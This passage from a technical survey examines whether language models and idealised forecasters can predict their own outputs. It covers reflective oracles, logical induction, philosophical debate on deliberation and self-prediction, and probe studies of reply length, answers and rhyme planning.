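Kleene's theorem also yields the contrary program if Q runs a predictor on the text it receives and then does the opposite of the prediction. A prediction about a self-referential program can therefore be correct or self-defeating, depending on what the program does with it. The theorem does not give a language model a copy of its own parameters, but the model can write "This answer has five words" without one.

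### Forecasting a probability

In the yes/no case, a correct forecast becomes possible if the model can answer at random. Suppose the model states a probability p that it will answer "yes", and then answers "yes" with probability 1 − p. The forecast is correct only if p = 1 − p, so p must be 1/2. The model then gives each answer with equal probability, so its forecast is correct but doesn't indicate which answer it will give.

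A correct forecast always exists if f(p), the probability of the outcome when the stated probability is p, varies continuously with p. The graph of f(p) starts on or above the diagonal f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the stated probability is correct.

For example, suppose a model refuses a certain request 20% of the time if it announces no forecast, and with probability 0.2 + 0.5p if it first announces a probability p of refusing. A forecast of 0.2 is right if unspoken, but announcing it raises the chance of refusal to 0.3. The correct announcement is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Fine-tuning a model to forecast itself may also shift the behaviour it is trying to forecast.

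There can be no fixed point if the probability of an answer jumps suddenly as the prediction changes. If the model must answer "yes" when its stated probability of "yes" is below 0.5 and "no" otherwise, no stated probability is correct. Even 0.5 fails, because the model then always answers "no". One solution is for the forecaster to randomise its response when the true probability is exactly at the threshold.

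### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this idea to define a consistent forecaster. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including some that no program could answer alone. A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but it cannot do this for every program that consults a halting oracle. A stronger oracle can handle those programs, but it has the same problem with programs that consult it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this hierarchy, in which no type of machine can answer every question about machines of its own type.

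A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. These programs may toss coins, and they must stop with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. Given a program M and a probability p, the oracle follows these rules:

| Chance that M outputs 1 | Oracle's response |
|---|---|
| above p | 1 |
| below p | 0 |
| exactly p | 0 or 1, possibly at random |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. The last rule makes this possible. For example, a program M can query the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and output the opposite of the response. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would always return 1, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would always return 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so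 1 − q must be 0.5. If p is 0.8 instead, the same reasoning shows that M outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

The oracle does not predict which number M will output on a given run. An ordinary randomised program cannot replace it, because machines with a reflective oracle are more powerful than such programs, as Demski and Garrabrant explain.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the oracle to games, including Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code, which Kleene's theorem allows. They cannot both predict each other correctly, because whichever player was going to lose would switch. If each runs the other's program to predict its choice, neither finishes.

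If both players consult the same reflective oracle, each chooses heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. When a game has several equilibria, several forecasts are consistent, as in the question about colours, and the oracle determines which comes true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to avoid the infinite regress in which players reason about each other's reasoning.

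### What logical induction proves about self-knowledge

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) studies a different kind of forecaster, which a computer could run in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones about what programs will do, and updates them each day as it learns new theorems. We can think of the probabilities as prices for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. The inductor sets its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

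One theorem is about the inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities. Take a list of sentences that a program can generate quickly, and let P_n(φ_n) be the probability that the inductor gives to the nth sentence on day n. Then there are error bounds ε_n, which shrink to zero as n grows, such that

if a + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b − δ_n, then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") > 1 − ε_n.

When a probability is more than δ_n away from both a and b, the inductor assigns near certainty, on the same day, to the correct answer about whether it lies between them. The theorem gives no guarantee for probabilities closer to a or b than that. The margin δ_n can shrink to zero, so the inductor's estimates of its own probabilities eventually become very precise.

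That exception allows paradoxical sentences, such as "On day n, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.8". A probability of 0.9 would make the sentence false, and a probability of 0.3 would make it true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's probabilities for such sentences converge to 0.8.

If the day-n price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be sure to pay $1, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, the share would be worthless, so they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

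Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking you a question. The friend asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this same claim a probability below 80%. The claim would be false if your confidence at that time were 80% or higher and true if it were lower, so your confidence would stay near 80%.

Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not need randomness. Each paradoxical sentence is either true or false, and someone with enough computing power can find out which by checking the price after day n. But as the list of sentences grows, the proportion that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, and no efficient method can find a systematic error in the prices.

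An inductor also learns to keep its current estimate of a quantity approximately equal to what it expects its later estimate to be. If every program on a quickly generated list halts, the inductor learns by day n to give the nth program a probability near 1 of halting, even if that program takes far longer than n days to run.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. Replacing a logical inductor's probabilities with nonsense on any finite number of days would not stop it from being a logical inductor, so the theorems do not guarantee that its next forecast will be accurate. They also do not apply to trained language models, which nobody has shown to meet the trading condition. The theorems do show that accurate knowledge of one's own probabilities is logically possible, even when some sentences refer to those probabilities.

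### Telling people what they will do

Philosophers have debated self-defeating forecasts mainly in connection with free will. In 1950, Karl Popper drew on Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a physical predictor cannot fully predict its own future, even if the laws of nature are deterministic. The brain scientist Donald MacKay made a related argument about human choice in his 1960 paper *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*.

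MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* gives a short version of the argument. Suppose you are about to choose between porridge and prunes, and an observer with complete knowledge of your brain and unlimited computing power calculates that you will choose porridge. If the observer tells you, your brain is no longer in the state the calculation assumed. The observer could try to allow for the effect of the forecast, but would then have to allow for the effect of the revised forecast, and so on forever. MacKay accepts that an observer who keeps quiet could predict your choice if your brain is deterministic.

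The observer can sometimes avoid the regress by looking directly for a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays true after you hear it. If you have no strong preference about breakfast and usually go along with suggestions, a forecast that you will eat porridge may be one. There is no fixed point for a person who always does the opposite of what is forecast, but most people are less contrary.

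MacKay has a better argument, which works even if the forecast comes true. You can decide whether to go along with a forecast, so hearing it gives you a new choice. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay says that some claims about a choice have different truth values for the person choosing and for onlookers. It seems simpler to say that a silent observer's forecast is about what you will do if you don't hear it, while an announced forecast is about what you will do after hearing it, so both can be true.

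In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács defends a stronger conclusion with the example of a circuit called the Negator. A predictor with perfect knowledge must forecast which of two bulbs will light at noon by pressing a red or blue button at 11:59. The Negator detects the choice and lights the other bulb, which it can do without consciousness or free will. No amount of knowledge or computing power can make the forecast correct.

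Takács concludes that no physical agent can predict itself, but the Negator only shows that a predictor must fail at certain tasks. The program that correctly announced its 531 characters succeeded at a different task. Takács, like Banerjee and colleagues in their argument about language models, infers "never" from "not always". In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Askell considers a more modest claim, that a free agent's choice cannot always be predicted, even with full information and without randomness.

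### Does deciding rule out predicting?

The philosopher Isaac Levi argues that "deliberation crowds out prediction." While you are deciding between two options, he says, you should not assign a probability to choosing either, even if nobody announces the prediction.

The argument uses a standard measure of a person's probability for an event, the highest price they would pay for a bet on it. For example, someone who would pay up to $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains is treating rain as 70% likely. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) applies this measure to a bet on your own action. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a bet that returns $10 if you choose tea. You can guarantee a win by choosing what you already wanted, so you should be willing to pay up to $10. If that price measures your probability, you are certain to choose tea. Coffee is then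 no longer a serious possibility, and there is nothing left to decide. Levi accepts that this is not a contradiction, but objects that it leaves principles of rational choice with no use.

*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) reconstructs a related argument by Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose coffee is worth $5 to you and tea $3. If a $7 bet returns $10 when you choose tea, you gain $3 from the bet, so tea and the bet are together worth $6 and you accept. If a $1 bet returns $2 when you choose tea, tea and the bet are together worth only $4, so you refuse and have coffee. You have paid 70% of the possible return on one bet and refused to pay 50% on the other, so your choices do not reveal a consistent probability of choosing tea.

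Rabinowicz replies that these examples show only that bets can fail to reveal your probabilities. The bet gives you a reason to choose tea, so it changes the behaviour it was supposed to measure. You may still have had a probability of choosing tea before anyone offered the bet. This seems a good reply to the betting arguments, though it does not show that such a probability would be useful while you decide.

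Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, argues against Levi's thesis more broadly. People deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If you think in the morning that you have a 50% chance of choosing red wine at dinner, it would be odd for that probability to vanish when you start to deliberate and another to appear when you finish. Onlookers can also assign probabilities to your choice, and you know more about your own inclinations than they do.

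In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common. A satnav has no current route while it recalculates, and a detective who has just found new evidence may have no settled view about the butler's guilt until she has thought it through. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a direct reply to Hájek, treats the issue as whether people who are still deciding can rationally use evidence about what they are likely to do. It argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis.

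James Joyce also rejects Levi's view. He argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) that people who are deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own actions, because those beliefs are closely tied to the causes of the actions. Suppose you have ordered coffee on 90 of the last 100 mornings. An onlooker should probably predict coffee, but you can decide on tea, and your decision is stronger evidence of what you will order than your record is.

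The disagreement may be mostly about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) point out that Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, whereas Levi does not. Joyce also accepts that people who are deliberating can legitimately ignore evidence about what they are likely to do, which is close to what Levi's supporters want. Liu and Price trace this idea to Frank Ramsey, who distinguished between finding out whether something is true and having the power to make it true.

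### Agents that predict their own actions

In some recent work, artificial agents assign probabilities to their own actions, which Levi rejects. In most theories of learning agents, the agent predicts its environment and treats its own behaviour as separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead defines agents that predict both what they will observe and what they will do. Each agent considers many possible "universes", which include the agent itself, and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability.

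If an agent initially gives the true universe a probability above zero, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. This condition is hard to meet when several agents predict one another, because each agent's hypotheses must include agents that predict it. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet the condition.

Self-prediction can change how these agents behave. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can treat their own choice as evidence about the copy's, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

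This reasoning might still hold even if Levi is right. Rabinowicz points out that an agent choosing this way needs the probability of each outcome given an action, but not the probability that it will take the action. The theory also describes idealised agents that start with a vast range of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues see it as a model for current AI systems that predict both actions and observations, but the convergence theorem does not show that those systems predict their own behaviour accurately.

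### Knowing by deciding

People who say "I'll have tea" are usually right because they have decided to have tea and keep to the decision. They do not need to study their past behaviour. Similarly, if a language model begins a reply with "I will give three reasons", those words stay in its context window and make it much more likely to give three reasons.

This kind of commitment can be more accurate than any outside forecast. Suppose a model that samples its tokens names each of five colours with probability 0.2. An observer who knows these probabilities can guess the colour correctly only one time in five. If the model first announces a colour and then always names the same one, its announcement is right every time. But the announcement was itself a random draw, so the model could not have reliably predicted which colour it would announce.

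A model can commit only to things it can bring about. The halving-and-tripling procedure from the section on computing cost takes 111 steps when it starts from 27. If a model announces that its calculation will take 90 steps, it can make this true only by making a mistake or stopping early. The prediction would then be correct, but the calculation would be wrong. Similarly, a model that states its answer to a hard problem before working it out may then write reasoning that supports the answer even if it is wrong.

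Researchers can separate forecasting from commitment by asking for the forecast in one conversation and the reply in another that does not include the forecast. The model then cannot make the forecast come true by reading and following it. But the two prompts necessarily differ, so the model may fail this test even if it could have predicted its reply in the original conversation.

Another approach is to edit the announcement. If a model writes "I will give three reasons", a researcher can change "three" to "five" and let the model continue. If it then gives five reasons, the announcement influenced the reply. The original announcement may still have been an accurate forecast, because the model might have given three reasons without announcing anything. To check this, the researcher also needs to count the reasons it gives when it makes no announcement.

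## What a model's internal state reveals before the first word

Unlike an announced forecast, a probe's reading of the hidden states does not affect the reply. Under greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic, the model's parameters and its hidden states for the prompt already determine every word, but the obvious way to recover the words is to run the remaining forward passes. A probe's usefulness depends on how much it can predict about the reply at this point with almost no further computation.

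### Length

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict the length of its reply. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven collections of prompts. Two collections contained instructions to count up to or down from a number no greater than 300. The other five contained mathematics problems, exam questions, trivia and other reasoning tasks. A linear probe estimated the number of tokens in each reply from the hidden states of every layer at the last token of the prompt.

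An average error in tokens means little by itself, because reply lengths are easy to guess when they hardly vary. Merzouk and colleagues therefore compared the probe's error with the error from always guessing the median length of the test replies, which gives the lowest average error of any constant guess. The table shows both errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts | Constant guess | Probe |
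|---|---|---|
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 |
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 166.3 | 115.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 204.2 | 117.2 |
| Long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) | 212.2 | 141.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.9 | 44.2 |

The probe did better than the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and collection tested. Outside the counting tasks, its error was 57% to 88% of the constant guess's.

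The error of 42.3 tokens on school mathematics is better than it looks. The software sampled the replies, so their lengths depended partly on chance. No predictor that sees only the prompt can foresee the spread of about 35 tokens between repeated replies to the same problem. The best possible improvement was therefore from 58.7 to about 35 tokens, and the probe achieved 69% of it. (The figure of 35 depends on a median of only nine replies, so the true limit is somewhere between 30 and 35.)

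Some of this improvement doesn't require access to the model, because long problems tend to need long solutions and the prompt shows how long a problem is. Merzouk and colleagues also fitted a simple formula based on the prompt's length and words. It missed by 50.5 tokens, achieving about half of the probe's gain over the constant guess.

A better predictor that uses only the prompt might recover more of the gain. Wen and colleagues compared a neural-network probe with one such prompt-only predictor, BERT, and the probe's advantage varied widely. On Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, the probe's predictions of Llama-3.1-8B's reply lengths were off by 47 tokens and BERT's by 103. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model, the probe was off by 189 tokens and BERT by 200 on the same collection.

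Merzouk and colleagues also excluded replies that ran past 1,024 tokens, which are the ones an operator might most want to foresee. For Llama-3.1-8B, this removed less than 0.5% of replies to school mathematics problems, about 15% of those to competition mathematics problems and more than 30% of those to the long reasoning problems. The experiment therefore does not show whether a probe could predict that a reply will exceed the limit.

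### Updating the estimate during the reply

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second linear probe to estimate, from the hidden states at each token of the reply, how many tokens remained. The baseline is a countdown that starts with the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the countdown was off by 44.0 tokens on average and the second probe by 36.6. The probe was more accurate than the countdown by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations, and less accurate by more than one token in five. In most cases, then, the hidden states gained information about the reply's length as the model wrote it.

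This probe's success depended on its training data. Merzouk and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on another. Versions trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 tests. Versions trained on counting beat it in only 2 of 28, both times when they were trained on counting up and tested on counting down. A probe for counting can succeed by reading the number in the prompt, which doesn't help with a question about history.

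Unlike a countdown, the probe's estimate of the remaining length can rise as the model writes. Qwen3-4B, a small model, occasionally writes "Wait" before correcting itself, and the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at that word. At comparable positions without it, the estimate fell by an average of 0.7. The model's state may have reflected the extra work ahead, or the probe may have given weight to the word itself because long stretches of text usually follow "Wait" in the training examples. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only 55 occurrences, all in replies where the probe's estimates were relatively poor. In one example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

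A probe applied partway through a reply can also seem to predict the remaining length when it mostly measures how much the model has already written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks to estimate how many tokens a model had already written. Using the output of the attention step in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, these networks accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in this number. Subtracting the number from a typical reply length gives a rough forecast of the remaining length without any information about what comes next.

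*LARFT* (2026) probes separately for information about past and future length. At the last token of a reply, its probes can recover the total length from the second layer onwards. At the first token, before the model has produced any real content, information about the coming length appears only around the tenth layer. Estimating a future length seems to take the network more processing than tracking a past one.

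### Changing the length by changing the state

Merzouk and colleagues next altered the hidden states. A linear probe's weights define a direction, and moving a state along it raises or lowers the probe's estimate. They added or subtracted a multiple of this direction in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B while the model solved school mathematics problems. Without any change, replies averaged 227 tokens. The strongest push they considered usable for shortening replies reduced the average to 155 tokens, and the equivalent push towards longer replies raised it to 283.

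Other layers responded less smoothly. In layer 16, a small push towards longer replies made 67% of them reach the limit. Merzouk and colleagues did not try random directions of the same size, so they cannot say how much of the effect was specific to the direction the probe found. They also did not measure whether the shortened and lengthened solutions were still correct.

Moon and colleagues had some success with a similar method. While the models summarised sentences, the researchers multiplied a few of the numbers in the second layer that were most closely related to length. Negative factors produced longer summaries, while positive factors produced shorter ones only when the prompt specified the lengths of both the original sentence and the summary.

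### Length predictors for servers

Companies can use a rough length estimate without knowing why it works. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, build a predictor from the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens. They combine the states in a weighted average, with weights

w_i = exp(H_i) / Σ exp(H_j),

where H_i is the entropy at token i, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. Tokens at which the model is uncertain therefore count for more. A small network turns the average into probabilities for 20 ranges of length, and the forecast is the mean of that distribution. On a new set of tests with long documents, reasoning problems and samples from model training, the average error was 111 tokens, compared with 146 for the best earlier method.

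Xie and colleagues argue that because a model can determine when to emit the end token, its internal states must contain signals about the eventual length. The ability to end a response does not prove this, since a model can recognise an ending without having foreseen it. The evidence for their method is its measured accuracy.

Predictors that used hidden states also had the lowest errors when predicting the lengths of replies from GPT-4 and Claude 2, at 87 and 68 tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those models' hidden states, so the predictor presumably read the states of a different model. If so, hidden states can be useful just because they summarize the prompt well, and a successful length probe is not necessarily evidence that a model contains special information about itself.

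Wen and colleagues' predictor reads the internal states of a small drafting network that many servers already run to save time. In this technique, called speculative decoding, the drafting network guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. Because the drafting network learns to predict several tokens ahead, Wen and colleagues expected its states to contain more information about where the reply would end. On one collection of conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the predictor's estimate of the reply's length, made before the reply began, was off by 71 tokens, compared with 92 for an ordinary probe. On two other collections, it was better by only one and four tokens.

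They then used the forecasts to run shorter requests first and spread the work across machines. Under heavy load, 99% of short requests finished within 39.0 seconds, down from 59.8. The forecasts were often wrong by dozens of tokens, but scheduling mainly requires identifying which requests are likely to be much shorter than others.

### A model that settles its length first

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it becomes a readable reply. Any space left after the end of the reply is filled with padding tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked one such model, from Google, to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first revision, the model was still uncertain about most of the words, but it gave padding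 a probability of nearly 100% at every position after the 55th. The finished reply had 50 tokens.

These probabilities give an estimate of the length without any trained probe. If p_i is the probability that position i contains padding, the expected length is

E(length) = Σ (1 − p_i).

For example, if the first two positions certainly contain text, the third has a 50% chance of containing text, and the rest are certainly padding, the expected length is 2.5 tokens. Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences they requested. After one revision, this estimate closely followed the final length, and after three revisions the match was almost perfect.

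All the prompts in this test were about photosynthesis, and each specified the number of sentences, which is a strong clue to the length. A diffusion model also has to fill every position in its block from the start, so it needs an early estimate of where the text will end. A left-to-right model can generate text without determining where it will end until it gets there.

The same design changes what "before the first word" means, because the model can revise its first words while later ones take shape. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. After a few revisions, its leading answer was 9. As the reasoning later in the block took shape, the model changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A left-to-right model would have had to choose the number before writing any reasoning.

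### The answer before the reasoning

The content of a reply can also be partly predicted from the prompt's hidden states. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama-3.1-8B explain its reasoning before choosing an answer. They trained linear probes to predict that answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, in the 18th of the model's 32 layers. The 27 datasets covered tasks such as answering multiple-choice exams, judging whether a review was positive, and checking factual claims.

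The probes predicted the model's choice 88% of the time on a set of science questions called ARC, but did much worse on several other sets. Ashok and May therefore allowed the probe to abstain. They used a separate set of questions to find the level of confidence above which the probe's predictions were right at least 90% of the time. If the probe reached that level on a new question, the system returned the predicted answer and skipped the reasoning. Otherwise, the model wrote its reply as usual.

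This reduced the number of forward passes by 65% on average. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points on any collection, and on average it rose slightly. When the probe wrongly predicted the model's answer, that answer was often wrong too, so replacing it did little harm and sometimes helped.

For these questions, the written reasoning often made no difference to the answer, but this does not mean that reasoning is always unnecessary. The system saved the most where the probe was confident, presumably on questions with a shortcut. If a problem needs thousands of dependent steps, the limits on a single forward pass still apply, and a probe on the prompt should not be able to find the answer.

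Ashok and May used the same method to predict other properties of the reply:

| Property | Share of prompts on which the probe made a prediction | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses a harmful request | more than 83% | over 90% |
| Whether it declines to answer an unanswerable question | more than 15% or 44%, depending on the collection | over 90% |
| Whether it follows a required data format (JSON) | more than 8% on two collections, none on a third | at least 84% |

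The 84% figure is below the 90% target, so the confidence threshold did not guarantee the intended accuracy on new prompts. The refusal result also needs a comparison with a separate classifier that reads only the text of the prompt. Many harmful requests are recognisable from their wording, so such a classifier could probably predict many of the refusals.

The probes did slightly worse on longer outputs, with a weak correlation of about −0.06. They scored close to chance when predicting whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can only use information that the model's state already encodes. A probe can predict that the model will choose B by detecting a leaning towards B, but to predict that B is wrong, it needs information about the right answer. A model with that information in an accessible form would probably not have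 chosen B.

In a comparison of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probes consistently did better on the larger ones. The probes' predictions were close to chance near the beginning of a question but improved markedly at the last few tokens of the prompt, once the model had processed the whole question.

### How far ahead the words are visible

Exact words are much harder to predict from a model's internal state than answers are. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token a model would write a given number of steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The models used greedy decoding, so the prompt had already determined the eighth token, but a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state could not recover it.

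*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar limit within chains of thought. The correct token was among a probe's five best guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined after that. Probes could predict further ahead only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which probes recovered some information about tokens four steps ahead in GPT-2, but only from certain layers.

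Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, argue that probes do not reliably measure this horizon. In one experiment, they trained a model with about 0.3 billion parameters on sequences from an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. Their probes were clearly better than chance only for the next token. They consider the result inconclusive, because a probe searching an enormous number of hidden values may miss information that is there. A powerful probe may err in the other direction by doing computations that the model never does.

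They prefer to measure mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compress all the hidden states for the prompt into one of 256 codes and the state behind each later token into one of 64, and count how often each pair of codes occurs together. For a model trained on the grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and the later codes fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first.

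The planning horizon was longer when the task required it. In another experiment, the model received a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Two correct routes and two dead ends of the same length started at point 1, so the model could not reliably choose the first step without tracing where it led. When the answer had two intermediate points, the prompt's code carried more information about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

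The hidden states also contained information about the correct route that the model did not take. On short paths, the prompt's code shared six to eight times as much information with that route as with a dead end, and on longer paths, 1.4 to 1.9 times as much. Finding information about a possible reply in the hidden states therefore does not establish that the model will write it.

These were small models trained for each task, and the codes discard most of the detail in the hidden states. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as comparisons within each experiment. The figures do not show how many tokens ahead language models in general can predict.

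### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a natural place to look for planning, because the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had expected the model to write word by word, without much forethought.

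Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Similar interventions at other positions did not change the ending.

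This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the features changed a word several tokens later, along with the words leading up to it. But it does not mean that someone reading the features could have been sure of the ending, because two candidates were active and the model still had to produce one.

Other models handle rhymes differently. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families: Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than probes at later positions. To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui swapped hidden states between two prompts, a method called activation patching:

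1. They ran the model on a line ending in one word, such as "fear", and saved the hidden states.
2. They ran it on a nearly identical line ending in another word, such as "fright".
3. During the second run, they replaced the hidden states at one position with the saved ones.
4. They checked whether the next line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright".

In one successful case, the model continued the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often replacing the states in every layer at a single position changed the rhyme.

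| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. Around its 30th layer, a few attention heads copied information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break, and later tokens used that copy. In the other models, the line break also contained information about the rhyme, but replacing it made almost no difference. Those models apparently attended to the original word when generating the rhyme.

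The test used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 replies each, and the results for Gemma-3-27B varied widely between pairs. Even so, the gap between its 67% and the 7% or less for every other model is too large to be due to chance in sampling. Ma and Rui do not know why Gemma differs. Size alone cannot explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger.

*What's the plan?* also finds that altering hidden states beforehand can change a later rhyme in many models. This does not always show that the model has already selected a word. Altering the states at the end of the first line may change only the sound that the next line has to match, with the model selecting a word when it reaches the end of that line.

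*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, under which a model plans only if the same internal representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that make it fit. For example, a representation of "accountant" should make the model write "an" instead of "a" before the noun. Some models pass this test in simple cases. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

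### Information that a model has, uses or can report

The rhyme experiments show that a probe can extract information from a hidden state even if the model does not use it there. This does not matter if the goal is only to forecast the output. A server can use a length estimate, and a safety monitor can use a prediction of refusal, as long as these predictions are accurate on the prompts each system receives.

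Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results on length because they have not shown that the model uses the information their probe detects. Their steering experiment shows that artificially changing the state changes the length of the output, but an artificial change can have effects that normal activity does not. They say that testing whether the model ordinarily relies on this information would require removing or replacing the natural activity along the steered direction and checking whether the length changes. The hidden state may represent a problem's difficulty rather than an intended length, and a difficult problem may then lead to a long solution.

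A model may also use information that it cannot report. To state a forecast, the model has to put into words whatever its hidden states contain about the coming reply, and ordinary training does little to teach it how. Asking "How long will your answer be?" also changes the prompt and therefore the hidden states. This may help explain why the stated length estimates that Wen and colleagues collected were much less accurate than a trained probe's.

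## Asking a model to predict a particular reply

A researcher can get a model's forecast of its own reply by asking one extra question, but scoring the forecast fairly is harder. The researcher has to keep the forecast from influencing the reply, and has to know how often a forecaster who knew nothing about the prompt would be right.

### The hypothetical question

Researchers usually first send the model a prompt and record its reply. In a new conversation, they present the same prompt as a hypothetical and ask the model to predict some property of its reply. The prediction is correct if it matches the recorded reply.

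Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "Add one animal to this list: heron, lynx, trout", and under greedy decoding the model replies "otter". The researcher then opens a new conversation and asks, "If someone asked you to add one animal to the list heron, lynx, trout, what would be the second letter of your reply? Answer with one letter." The correct answer is "t", but it would be "a" for a model that would have added "badger", so the researcher has to run the model on the first prompt to know which answer is correct.

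The separate conversation prevents the model from choosing an animal to fit its prediction. The one-letter limit stops it from writing "otter" first and then reading off the second letter. Because the question asks for a letter, the model also can't succeed by ignoring the "if" and answering the original prompt with "otter".

In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues asked a range of models hypothetical questions about the models' own outputs. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), several, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well".

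### Why the commonest answer is the baseline

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 lists of animals, and the second letter of its reply is "a" for 30 of them. Always guessing "a" would be right 30% of the time without looking at the lists. If the model's predictions are right 35% of the time, it has shown only a little knowledge of its individual replies, even though guessing letters at random would be right about 4% of the time. Comparing the model's score with that of always guessing "a" matters most after training, because a model that has seen many examples can learn which answer is most common.

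Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, build this baseline into their scores. They call the rule a dummy predictor and define

skill = the model's score − the dummy predictor's score.

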